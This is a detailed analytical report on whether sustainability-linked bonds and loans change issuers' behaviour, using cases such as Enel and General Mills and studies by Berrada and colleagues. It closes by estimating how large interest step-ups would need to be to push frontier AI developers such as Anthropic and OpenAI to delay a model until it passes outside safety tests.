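The $500 million seven-year bond from the earlier sections has a maximum penalty of $3.75 million. A committed company that improves twice as fast as before would have a 14% chance of missing the target and an expected penalty of about $0.5 million, compared with 39% and about $1.5 million for an uncommitted company that continues its past trend. The bond signals commitment only if the benefit over seven years lies between those two expected penalties.

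The lower yield alone would be consistent with uncommitted companies staying away. If investors believed that every issuer was committed, they would pay about $0.5 million for the possible extra coupons and another $0.35 million to $0.7 million for the label, a total of $0.9 million to $1.2 million. An uncommitted company would expect to pay back more than that.

But the range allows for little other benefit. If a better reputation were worth another $0.6 million over seven years, the uncommitted company would also gain by selling a linked bond. Even a company certain to miss its target would pay only $3.75 million, less than 0.04% of the value of a $10 billion company. A step-up of 25 basis points can therefore make the label informative only if the label is worth very little, and companies that want it for their reputation presumably think it is worth more.

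#### Adding the cost of the effort

Berrada and colleagues add the cost of working towards the target to their model of sustainability-linked bonds, and compare this cost with the extra amount investors pay because they value the environmental improvement.

- If investors pay more than the effort costs, every company gains by issuing, and the bond reveals nothing about commitment.
- If the effort costs more than investors pay, only a company willing to lose money to demonstrate its commitment will issue. Investors can then tell the two kinds of company apart.

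The second case seems to describe most real bonds, since investors pay so little for the label. But Berrada and colleagues assume throughout that the penalty is large enough to make every issuer do the work. Without that assumption, an uncommitted company could sell the bond, do nothing and risk the step-up.

On the $500 million bond, doubling the pace of emissions cuts lowers the chance of missing the target from 39% to 14%, which saves about $0.94 million in expected penalties before discounting. The model's signal therefore works only if the faster cuts cost less than $0.94 million but more than the $0.35 million to $0.7 million that investors pay for the label. Few companies that can borrow $500 million could double their pace for so little. If the cuts cost more, a committed company may still make them for its own reasons, but issuing the bond doesn't prove that it will.

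Investors also cannot see how much a company spends to meet its target, so they cannot tell a company that spends heavily from one that would have met the target anyway. Berrada and colleagues suggest that requiring companies to disclose this cost in the bond's prospectus would help.

### Whether public scrutiny supplies the missing cost

Reputational damage from missing a target could make up for a small step-up if it were large enough. Suppose the label is worth $10 million to a company, or 0.1% of a market value of $10 billion. To deter an uncommitted company with a 39% chance of a miss, the penalty and the damage must total about $25.6 million. The damage would have to account for about $22 million of that, nearly six times the maximum penalty.

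Enel's missed target, the largest test so far, gives little sign of damage on that scale. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) puts the total extra interest at up to about €96 million if all the affected bonds stay outstanding to maturity, but concludes that the company had not even lost face. Enel had a good excuse, because the Italian and Spanish governments had made power companies burn more coal after Russia invaded Ukraine. It reported the miss in a sustainability report of some 500 pages, made no separate statement and declined interviews about it.

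In another article, GlobalCapital reports that the bonds with rising coupons gained value while Enel's other bonds barely moved. If investors had thought the miss made Enel a worse borrower, the other bonds should have fallen. Enel's case shows that a miss need not damage an issuer's standing with lenders, although Enel's miss was well explained and an inexcusable one might do more harm.

Enel's results also show that embarrassment over missed targets is a poor test of commitment, because it punishes ambitious companies and spares those that choose easy targets. Enel aimed to emit less than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour in 2023 but emitted 160. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate targets against climate science, required only 246. If Enel had aimed for 246, it would have met that target easily, paid no penalty and avoided embarrassment.

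Scrutiny works only if investors examine how hard a target is to meet before they buy the bond. GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* (2023) reports that many find this difficult and time-consuming, and that some treat a sustainability-linked bond as an ordinary one. The targets for most sustainability-linked loans are not public, so investors cannot examine them.

Targets may become easier still, as issuers are expected to set more realistic ones after a string of misses in 2025, according to IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough*. That would reduce embarrassment for issuers, but it would also make the label less informative unless the earlier targets were out of reach.

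GlobalCapital defends linked bonds as a way to draw investors' attention to targets that a company's board has already chosen, with a small payment if the company misses them. It rejects the idea that the bonds should test or change the company. On this view, even a target that looks too easy is useful information, because investors might never have noticed it otherwise. This is a reasonable account of why an honest company might issue a linked bond, but it makes the bond's value depend on investors paying attention, which they often don't.

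### Whether the label brings in more investors

A company might accept the cost of a linked bond if the bond attracted investors who would not buy its ordinary bonds. The extra demand could help it sell a larger amount, or sell when markets are weak, even if it doesn't reduce the yield much.

One measure of demand for a new bond is its cover ratio, the value of investors' orders divided by the size of the bond. ABN AMRO's *ESG Strategist* gives an average of 4.06 for green bonds in late 2025, compared with 3.63 for investment-grade bonds in general, or 3.76 after controlling for credit ratings. Even green, the most popular label, is therefore associated with only about 8% more orders for a bond of the same size. The comparison doesn't include sustainability-linked bonds, so we can't assume they get the same benefit.

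Investors prefer green bonds. In another edition, ABN AMRO reports that green bonds made up 86% of sustainable bonds issued in euros in 2025, compared with 4% for sustainability-linked bonds. *ABN AMRO ESG Investor Survey*, an earlier survey of 55 investors by de Barros Fritz and Teixeira, found that more of them were allowed to buy sustainability-linked bonds than the year before, but that many saw room for improvement in the market. This suggests that permission to buy was not the main obstacle.

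Stephan Kippe, head of ESG research at Commerzbank, told clients in 2024 that sustainability investors "almost completely ignored" sustainability-linked bonds. GlobalCapital wrote that this might be an exaggeration but reported that many other bankers had said the same. The bonds do have some large supporters, including the asset managers Amundi, Axa Investment Managers, Federated Hermes and Pimco.

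Enel's head of finance, Alessandro Canta, disagrees with the bankers. He said Enel does get a price benefit, and that otherwise it would have given investors the step-up for nothing. However, GlobalCapital reports that in October 2023 the bonds whose coupons rose only months later were trading at about the same level as Enel's other bonds, and sometimes more cheaply. Enel may have gained when it first sold them, but by that October investors were paying little or nothing for the possible step-up.

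GlobalCapital argues that investors don't pay more for bonds with sustainability step-ups because they don't expect a missed target to cost them anything. They did pay more for the bonds that European companies with credit ratings just above junk used to sell, whose coupons rose by 125 basis points if the company lost its investment-grade status. Investors feared a downgrade and wanted to be compensated if it happened.

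#### European fund rules

Part of the weak demand comes from the European Union's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which governs how funds describe their sustainability. Its strictest category, Article 9, is for funds whose objective is sustainable investment. Many investors have concluded that these funds cannot use linked bonds to demonstrate their sustainability credentials. Some funds in the broader Article 8 category, such as a private debt fund run by the asset manager Alcentra, do count linked debt.

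The European Commission has proposed replacing these categories with "sustainable", "transition" and "ESG basics". At least 70% of a fund's investments would have to follow the strategy its category claims, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). In Environmental Finance's *Can a new SFDR category solve the EU's transition finance problem?*, Anyve Arakelijan of the European fund managers' association objects that general-purpose government bonds would count only towards ESG basics. Those that funded specified projects could enter the two higher categories. On that reading, a linked bond from a country such as Slovenia or Chile would have no advantage over its ordinary bonds.

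EU member states have since proposed a way for public-sector debt to qualify for the transition category, so the final treatment is uncertain. The advisory firm MainStreet Partners, quoted by IPE, expects the reform to push funds further towards green bonds. According to Mondaq, the rules are unlikely to become law until late 2027 or early 2028, so any effect will be slow.

#### Central bank collateral

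Banks can borrow from the European Central Bank by pledging bonds as collateral, which makes eligible bonds more attractive to own. The ECB (2020) decided to accept linked bonds from January 2021 and said it might also buy them under its asset purchase programmes. Koranyi reported for Reuters that the bonds' targets must relate to the EU's environmental objectives or to the United Nations goals on climate change or environmental damage. A bond linked only to the share of women in management, for example, would not qualify.

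The decision mainly removed a disadvantage. According to ICMA, linked bonds had been ineligible because of their variable coupons. Ordinary fixed-rate bonds could already qualify, so a company that chose a linked bond before 2021 gave up the chance to be eligible.

### What the label costs a bond issuer

The issuer of a linked bond usually pays for an outside opinion before the sale, lawyers to draft the extra terms, yearly reporting and a reviewer to verify the result. These costs depend more on the complexity of the indicators than on the size of the bond. The label discount has to cover them all, but a discount worth about $60,000 a year on a $500 million bond is worth only $12,000 a year on a $100 million one.

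Large companies can spread the cost over more debt, and Berrada and colleagues found that they are much more likely to issue linked bonds. Companies that have already sold green bonds are also much more likely to issue them, and they have the staff and systems to collect the data. The additional cost may be small for a company that already publishes audited emissions figures.

The risk of embarrassment is harder to price. An issuer can be embarrassed by missing a hard target or by being accused of greenwashing over an easy one. GlobalCapital considers fear of such accusations the main reason for the market's decline, and thinks banks worry about them even more than issuers do. Chief financial officers have another reason for caution. If a company misses an ordinary sustainability target, its operating managers have to explain why, but if the target is attached to a bond, the finance department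 also has to find the money for the penalty.

Even Enel has become less firm in its commitment to sustainability-linked bonds. Before it missed its target, it had promised to make all its future senior bonds (its ordinary unsecured debt) sustainability-linked. It did not repeat that promise when it reported the miss. When GlobalCapital asked, the company said only that it would continue to issue sustainability-linked bonds and aimed to have 70% of its debt from sustainable sources by 2026. Italian issuers still accounted for about 44% of Europe's sustainability-linked bonds in 2025, according to AFME's *ESG Finance Report Q4 2025* (2026).

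Other labels also now offer issuers less relative to their costs. IFC's *Emerging Market Sustainable Bonds* (2026) attributes the fall in labelled issuance in developing countries to tighter disclosure rules, rising costs and a price advantage that has nearly disappeared, even though investor demand has held up. In Europe, ING's *Sustainable Debt Outlook 2026* points out that strong demand makes ordinary bonds easy to sell, so companies have less reason to pay for a label. It describes sustainability-linked debt as the weak spot among labelled products.

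## When a penalty is large enough to change behaviour

Once a company has sold a sustainability-linked bond, it has both the money and the label. The bond's effect on its behaviour then depends on how the cost of reaching the target compares with the cost of missing it. Berrada and colleagues expressed this comparison as an incentive condition, which we can use to calculate how much effort a penalty of the usual size would justify.

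### The incentive condition

In the model, a company sells a bond and repays it one period later. In between, it can either try to reach the target, for example by installing cleaner equipment, or do nothing. Effort costs money and makes success more likely but not certain. The manager cares only about the company's average financial result.

Suppose the penalty is $10 million, the interest rate is 5%, and effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%.

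- Without effort, the company pays the penalty half the time, which costs it $5 million on average.
- With effort, it pays the penalty a fifth of the time, which costs it $2 million on average.
- Effort therefore saves $3 million on average. The saving comes a year later, so it is worth $3 million ÷ 1.05, or about $2.9 million, when the company has to decide.

The effort is worthwhile if it costs less than $2.9 million. In general, effort pays if:

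penalty × rise in the chance of success ÷ (1 + interest rate) > cost of effort

The condition does not depend on the price investors paid for the bond. If they overpaid by $4 million, the company keeps the extra $4 million whether or not it makes the effort, so the difference between the two choices stays the same. Berrada and colleagues found the same condition in all four cases they worked through, in which investors did or did not expect effort and did or did not value a better environment. An issuer with a "free lunch" therefore has as much reason to meet its target as one that sold an identical bond at a fair price.

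Praise when the bond is launched likewise gives the company no reason to work towards its target later if it would keep its better reputation after a miss. If a miss would destroy that reputation, the loss counts as part of the penalty, so fear of public embarrassment does give the company a reason to make an effort.

Berrada and colleagues also show that a reward for success creates the same incentive as a penalty of equal size for failure. A loan margin that can move by 5 basis points either way therefore puts $500,000 a year at stake on $500 million of drawn debt. If effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, the borrower can justify spending up to $125,000 a year on it. If the borrower has drawn only $100 million of the $500 million loan, that limit falls to $25,000.

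### What the usual penalty can pay for

The maximum penalty on the General Mills bond is about $6.9 million. Feldhütter and colleagues estimated that issuers have on average a 61% chance of meeting a target if they continue their past trend, and an 86% chance if they improve twice as fast and their results vary half as much. If those figures applied to General Mills, faster and steadier emissions cuts would make it 25 percentage points less likely to owe the penalty. That would justify spending about $1.7 million on the cuts, or about $1.45 million when discounted to the day the bond was sold.

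The rise from 61% to 86% is based on assumptions about commitment rather than a measured effect of effort, so a particular company might gain more or less. But even if effort turned certain failure into certain success, the penalty would justify spending at most the full $6.9 million.

The penalty can also be expressed as a price on carbon. General Mills had to cut its yearly emissions from 0.75 to 0.59 million tonnes, a reduction of 0.16 million. Missing the target would cost $1.25 million a year, which is about $8 for each tonne of the required cut.

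Power stations and factories in the European Union's emissions trading system must hand over an allowance for every tonne they emit, which traded at roughly €60 to €90 in 2025. The bond's implied price is about a tenth of that. To match a carbon price of $80 a tonne, General Mills would have to risk $12.8 million a year. That would take a step-up of about 2.6 percentage points on its $500 million bond, or the usual 25 basis points on $5.1 billion of debt.

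Even $8 is a high estimate, because it assumes the company would certainly miss the target without effort and certainly meet it with effort. If effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, the company saves an average of $312,500 a year, or about $2 per tonne.

Enel's penalty was similarly small per tonne. The company missed its 2023 target by 12 grams per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 2.4 million tonnes at about 200 terawatt-hours of generation a year. The extra interest of €25 million a year therefore came to about €10 a tonne. According to IPE, the ten bonds affected made up about a third of Enel's €29.5 billion of linked bonds. If the same target had applied to all of them, the penalty would have been about €31 a tonne.

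### Companies just short of the target

Dividing the penalty by the whole required cut gives an average price per tonne. A carbon tax applies to every tonne, but a step-up is all or nothing, so the last few tonnes before the target can be worth far more than the average. The table shows how much interest General Mills would save per tonne by closing gaps of different sizes between its emissions and the target.

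| Shortfall without further effort | Interest saved per tonne, each year |
| --- | --- |
| 160,000 tonnes | $8 |
| 50,000 tonnes | $25 |
| 15,000 tonnes | $83 |
| 5,000 tonnes | $250 |
| 1,000 tonnes | $1,250 |

If the company expected to miss its target by 5,000 tonnes, the step-up would be a stronger incentive than the European carbon price. The two are about equal at a shortfall of 16,000 tonnes, or 2% of the company's 2020 emissions.

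Outside that narrow range, the incentive is weak. A company that has already reached its target saves nothing by cutting another tonne, and neither does one that cannot reach its target in time, because the step-up is the same whether it misses by 1% or by 50%. Emissions also vary from year to year for reasons managers can't control, so a company may not know that it is close until shortly before the deadline. By then it has no time to rebuild a factory, but it may still be able to postpone some production or buy renewable electricity for the test year. Since most bonds test the target only once, a temporary reduction would be enough to avoid the penalty.

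A step-up that grows with the shortfall would give more companies some incentive, but it would weaken the incentive for those close to the target.

### Whether issuers cut emissions faster

The best evidence that linked bonds change behaviour comes from Berrada and colleagues, who found that issuers reduced their carbon intensity about 7 percentage points a year faster after selling one. Carbon intensity here means greenhouse gas emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, divided by its revenue.

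The study compared 100 companies that had issued linked bonds with thousands that had not, or had not yet, using data from 2018 to 2023. It adjusted for company size, profitability, debt, market valuation and anything that affected all companies in a given year. Most versions of the comparison gave a difference of 6 percentage points. The estimate of 7 is for bonds with environmental targets and also adjusts for permanent differences between companies. Its margin of error runs from about 2 to 12 percentage points.

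The difference is large, since carbon intensity fell by only about 6% a year on average. Its timing is also plausible, because the gap opened in the year after the sale and issuers had not been improving faster than other companies before it. Berrada and colleagues conclude that the average issuer satisfies the incentive condition, meaning that its penalty is large enough to make effort worthwhile.

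But carbon intensity can fall because emissions fall or because revenue rises. After issuing, companies reduced their intensity by an average of 13% a year, compared with 5% for other companies, while their total emissions fell by only 3% a year, compared with 2% for the others. These averages imply that revenue grew by about 11% a year at issuers and 3% at other companies, so most of the gap in intensity seems to come from issuers' faster revenue growth.

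Energy and commodity prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, and utilities and basic materials producers were the two largest issuer groups. A power company that sold the same electricity at a higher price would have reduced its carbon intensity without cutting emissions. Adjusting for industry and year would not fully remove this effect, because the adjustment for each year is the same for every industry. When Berrada and colleagues tested total emissions, they found mostly larger percentage cuts by issuers, but the results were not consistently significant.

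#### Whether the penalty could have caused the cuts

Suppose the extra 7 percentage points did come entirely from lower emissions. General Mills is a useful example because its emissions of 0.75 million tonnes are close to the sample median of about 0.8 million. If it cut emissions by 7% a year over four years when they would otherwise have stayed level, it would avoid about 490,000 tonnes. The $1.7 million that the penalty justifies spending would then come to about $3.50 per tonne avoided.

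Some cuts are that cheap, but those that save enough energy pay for themselves, so a company has a financial reason to make them even without a linked bond. When a company makes more expensive cuts, the penalty is too small to be the main reason.

#### Companies that already planned to cut

The simplest alternative explanation is that companies sell linked bonds when they already expect their emissions to fall. Berrada and colleagues found no difference between issuers and other companies before the sale, which rules out a long-standing trend but not cuts that were already planned. For example, if a power company had approved a wind farm before it sold the bond, its emissions would fall only once the farm was running.

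Several facts support this explanation. Issuers tend to be large, to have sold green bonds before and to have above-average environmental ratings. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate that the average issuer would probably meet its target just by continuing its past trend. Berrada and colleagues also found larger improvements at more profitable issuers. Since the step-up costs a profitable company no more than an unprofitable one, this suggests that the ability to pay for improvements matters more than the penalty.

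The timing is also a little too quick for new projects. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) studied companies that adopted science-based targets, which are public commitments with no interest penalty, and found that emissions took years to fall. If a linked bond prompted a company to start planning cuts, most of those cuts should also come after the first year.

#### Publicity and management attention

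The same research on science-based targets offers some support for the idea that a public promise can change conduct without a penalty. Companies with good carbon records were more likely to adopt the targets, but the best of them still improved afterwards. The study suggests that harder targets and public scrutiny gave them new momentum. Companies with poor records made little progress, perhaps because they lacked the organisation and knowledge. A linked bond might likewise help companies that can already cut emissions and do little for the rest.

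A bond could also lead managers to notice cheap improvements they had overlooked. A factory might waste energy for years because nobody senior has asked about it. Once the company's interest bill depends on emissions, the chief financial officer has a reason to ask, even if the penalty is small.

Larger step-ups should produce larger cuts if the penalty matters, but if attention is what matters, a step-up of 10 basis points should work almost as well as one of 50. This is hard to test because step-ups vary so little in size. In Berrada and colleagues' sample, the median was 25 basis points, and at least half were between 25 and 37.

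Issuers also choose the size of the penalty. A company that is sure to meet its target can offer a large step-up at almost no risk, so a link between large step-ups and large cuts would not prove that the step-ups caused the cuts. Berrada and colleagues found that companies that had sold more than one linked bond improved faster. These companies had more money at stake, which may explain the difference, but they may also have been more confident or committed from the start.

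Companies' existing plans, together with revenue growth, are probably the largest part of the explanation. Publicity and attention may also have contributed. The penalty itself could have made a clear difference only for companies that were close to their targets or could make cuts very cheaply.

### Conflicting evidence from loans

Sustainability-linked loans carry smaller penalties and get less publicity than sustainability-linked bonds, so they should change behaviour less. Most studies support this, including those by Du and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The main exception is *Green versus sustainable loans* (Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova, 2023), which found large improvements in European borrowers' ESG scores. *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* (Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, 2023) used a different agency's scores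 and found no significant change. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) measured emissions as well as scores.

| | Loans studied | Measure | Result for linked loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dursun-de Neef and colleagues | European borrowers, 2014–2019 | Refinitiv scores, 0 to 100 | 8.7 points higher for each standard deviation of loan volume relative to company size |
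| Auzepy and colleagues | EU and US borrowers, 2017–2022 | MSCI scores, 0 to 10 | 0.16 points lower, not significant |
| de Novellis and colleagues | Syndicated loans, 2018–2022 | Emissions up to three years later | No significant change |

An improvement of 8.7 points is very large, since the average European company scored about 52 in 2019. Dursun-de Neef and colleagues found even larger gains in environmental scores (9.8 points) and governance scores (13.9). They describe these as long-term effects, but linked loans barely existed before 2017 and the data end in 2019, so few borrowers can have had a linked loan for long. Those early borrowers may also have been unusually keen to improve. The estimate depends on how much a company borrowed through linked loans, and companies with ambitious plans may have chosen to borrow more.

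The ESG scores may explain part of the disagreement. Auzepy and colleagues avoided scores from Asset4, the older name for Refinitiv's ESG data, because other researchers had found signs that past scores had been revised. Any agency's scores can also improve because a company publishes more information or adopts new policies, even if its emissions stay the same.

Auzepy and colleagues compared 187 borrowers with linked loans to 225 similar companies with ordinary ones. Their simplest comparison showed an improvement of 0.29 points out of 10. This improvement shrank to 0.08 once they removed permanent differences between companies, and a method better suited to loans signed in different years showed a fall of 0.16. The margin of error for that last estimate runs from a fall of 0.37 to a rise of 0.06, so a large average improvement is unlikely.

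They also graded 364 loans from 0 to 6 on the quality of their indicators and terms, including whether the contract had a penalty and whether an outsider checked the results. The average grade was 3.47. Only 15% of the loans had a clear benchmark for the target, and 42% used indicators that were not financially material to the borrower's industry. But loans graded 3.5 or higher were no more likely than the others to improve the borrower's scores. Better terms alone therefore did not seem to help, although even the best-designed loans had small ratchets.

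de Novellis and colleagues provide the most useful check because emissions are less open to interpretation than scores. They found no significant fall in emissions one, two or three years after a linked loan, whether or not the contract had clear, measurable environmental targets. Borrowers with clear targets did get better environmental scores than other linked borrowers, especially after three years. Since their emissions did not fall significantly more, the higher scores may partly reflect better disclosure.

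Green loans, which must fund environmental projects, were followed by large falls in emissions after two and three years. That comparison includes only 30 green loans, against 196 sustainability-linked ones. De Novellis and colleagues also warn that borrowers do not choose their type of loan at random, so the results do not strictly show cause and effect. For example, a company that takes out a green loan has usually already decided to build something.

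There is little reason to think that the usual margin ratchet changes what borrowers do. This is consistent with the incentive condition, under which a ratchet on a typical $500 million loan justifies spending at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

### When a fine becomes a price

The incentive condition assumes that the manager has no reason to reach the target except the penalty. On that assumption, a small penalty might be ineffective, but it could not do harm. However, managers may also feel obliged to keep a promise, and a small penalty can weaken that feeling by making it seem acceptable to break the promise and pay.

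The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but there was no penalty for coming late, and a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

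Lateness rose at the centres that introduced the fine and settled at almost twice its original level. It stayed high after they removed the fine in the seventeenth week. Lateness changed little at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine was about 0.7% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. If General Mills missed its targets on both its bond and its loan, the penalties would be a similar share of its yearly interest bill, at 0.52%.

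The researchers also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the consequences were mild. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, and only six centres, all in one city, introduced the fine.

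In another study from the same year, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern with rewards, in which a tiny payment lowered performance and a larger one raised it. Students who received a tiny payment for each correct answer in a test got about 23 of 50 questions right, compared with 28 for students who received no payment for correct answers. Those paid ten times as much per correct answer got about 35 right.

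There is also some evidence that organisations can respond this way. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010) studied fines that Norwegian hospitals could charge the owners of care homes, mainly local governments, when patients who were ready to leave had nowhere to go. Patients stayed in hospital longer where the fines applied. This case is closer to corporate debt than the day-care experiment is, because public bodies with budgets and accountants paid the fines.

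#### Whether this applies to linked debt

A step-up resembles a fine in some ways. It gives managers an exact price for missing the target, and that price is usually low compared with the cost of cutting emissions. Borrowers have often set the target before taking on the debt, and the penalty could weaken that earlier commitment. Auzepy and colleagues found that only 22% of sustainability-linked loans used indicators that did not match the borrower's stated sustainability goals. After Enel missed its target, an investor raised a concern with IPE that such events could weaken issuers' motivation to improve.

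Unlike a late parent, who inconveniences a teacher they know, a company that misses an emissions target does no particular harm to its bondholders, who receive more interest. Its managers may therefore feel little guilt towards investors that the step-up could remove. Companies also routinely weigh costs against benefits, so a board may have treated the target as a financial decision even before it carried a penalty.

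A missed bond target is also public, unlike the day-care fine, and a step-up can draw attention to a failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed in a long sustainability report. The payment adds to the embarrassment if investors and journalists treat it as proof of failure, but works more like the fee in Haifa if they treat it as settling the matter. Experts quoted by Sustainable Investor argue that recent penalties strengthen the market's credibility in the long term.

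To test which happens, researchers would need to compare companies that attached a small penalty to an existing target with similar companies that kept the same kind of target without a penalty. Existing comparisons give little sign that small penalties worsen companies' sustainability performance. Bond issuers' carbon intensity fell faster after they sold the bonds, and most loan studies found no clear change. Kim and colleagues did find a decline, but it was among borrowers with opaque loans, who had made few public promises that they could break.

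## What penalties of this size would mean for a frontier AI developer

No developer or lender has publicly announced a bond or loan whose interest depends on a measure of AI safety. We can still estimate how one would affect a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). The incentive condition applies to delaying an AI model just as it does to making a factory cleaner, and to use it we need figures for the developer's debt and the cost of the delay.

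### What exists so far

The closest proposal is AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary that adapts the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company that would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high coupon. If an AI system caused a disaster that met the contract's definition, the money would pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

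This is insurance rather than borrowing, because the developer never spends the investors' money. The investors would lose money in a disaster, so they would have a reason to watch the developer closely, whereas holders of sustainability-linked debt earn more when the borrower misses its targets.

The sums are small, though. AI Frontiers suggests that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year, at a coupon of 10% to 14%, for total cover of $350 million to $500 million. On $100 million of cover, a developer paying 14% would pay $4 million a year more than one paying 10%. If the market grew to $5 billion and each developer took a fifth of it, the difference would be $40 million a year. These differences seem too small to create the "strong financial incentives to improve safety standards" predicted in the commentary.

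Developers' existing debt contains terms that depend on commercial performance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a $15 billion credit line whose margin depends on its credit rating, according to 董 (2026), *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*. The margin would be 75 basis points with an A rating and 125 with BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. This 50-basis-point difference is about ten times the usual sustainability adjustment on a loan.

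A larger step-up appears in Anthropic's agreement with the chip company Broadcom, which has committed to take up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. That 400-basis-point increase is 16 times the usual step-up on a linked bond. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. These terms show that lenders and suppliers can write demanding conditions into a developer's financing when they care about the result.

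### How developers pay for their growth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June (EconoTimes, 2026, *FT*).

Anthropic pays no interest on most of its funding. In November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If it had borrowed that money with a 25-basis-point step-up, missing a target would have cost it about $203 million a year, but shares carry no interest rate to raise.

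Even Anthropic's debt is partly like equity. At the end of June, all $6.2 billion of its current debt was in convertible notes held by Amazon, which can exchange them for shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that, at the offer price of $83, the notes gave Amazon a claim on shares worth about $152.8 billion. A step-up of 25 basis points on $6.2 billion would add $15.5 million a year in interest, or about 0.01% of that claim.

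Besides the $15 billion credit line, Anthropic reportedly has options to raise up to $77 billion through further convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It has also signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure.

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that its adjusted losses widened over the same period. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

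OpenAI also has better access to equity than most borrowers. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its bank credit is smaller. Over the summer, it added a $520 million line from Bank of America to an older, undrawn facility, bringing its available credit to more than $5 billion (Outlook Business, *anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of ipo*).

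The companies that borrow the most in the AI industry are often the ones that own the chips. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom hardware and lease it to Anthropic (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). An earlier deal of the same kind raised $35 billion. Anthropic will use the chips, but the leasing companies owe the combined $98 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, borrowed more directly by selling $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June.

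### What the usual penalties would cost

The table applies a 25-basis-point step-up to bonds and notes and a 5-basis-point adjustment to credit lines. The last column shows how long the developer would take to bring in revenue equal to the extra interest, based on Anthropic's third-quarter sales and OpenAI's pace of $50 billion a year.

| Debt | Extra interest a year | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
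| $10 billion bond, Anthropic | $25 million | 3.3 hours |
| $10 billion bond, OpenAI | $25 million | 4.4 hours |
| Anthropic's $15 billion credit line, fully drawn | $7.5 million | 1 hour |
| $5 billion of OpenAI credit lines, fully drawn | $2.5 million | 26 minutes |
| Anthropic's $42 billion of Broadcom notes, fully issued | $105 million | 13.7 hours |

The $10 billion bonds are hypothetical, but the credit lines are real. The ratchet would cost nothing while the lines were undrawn. If the commitment fee also rose by 1 basis point, Anthropic would pay an extra $1.5 million a year on an undrawn line and OpenAI about $500,000.

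The Broadcom notes would produce the largest penalty, but Anthropic would not have to pay it for some time. Interest on those notes is added to the principal every quarter instead of being paid in cash, and a step-up would presumably work the same way.

A step-up on the leasing companies' $98 billion would come to $245 million a year. But the leasing companies don't control how Anthropic tests its models, so the penalty could influence Anthropic only if they passed it on as higher rent under the lease. It would then equal about 32 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

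### How large a step-up would have to be

We can turn the incentive condition around to find the step-up that would make a safety measure worth its cost:

required step-up = cost of the measure ÷ (debt × years the step-up runs × rise in the chance of compliance)

Suppose a developer has promised that its next model will pass an outside safety test before release. Delaying the model to fix its faults would cost $1 billion and raise the chance of passing by 50 percentage points, perhaps from 40% to 90%. The developer has $10 billion of linked debt, and the step-up would last three years.

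The required step-up is $1 billion ÷ ($10 billion × 3 × 0.5) = 6.67%, or 667 basis points, nearly 27 times the usual step-up. This estimate is low because the developer bears the cost of the delay now and would pay the penalty later. Discounting three yearly payments at 9%, the normal rate on the Broadcom notes, raises it to about 790 basis points.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were, without discounting.

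| Change | Required step-up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 667 bp |
| The delay costs $100 million | 67 bp |
| The delay costs $5 billion | 3,333 bp |
| The linked debt is $42 billion | 159 bp |
| The linked debt is $92 billion | 72 bp |
| The step-up runs for one year | 2,000 bp |
| The step-up runs for six years | 333 bp |
| The delay raises the chance of passing by 10 points | 3,333 bp |
| The delay turns certain failure into certain success | 333 bp |

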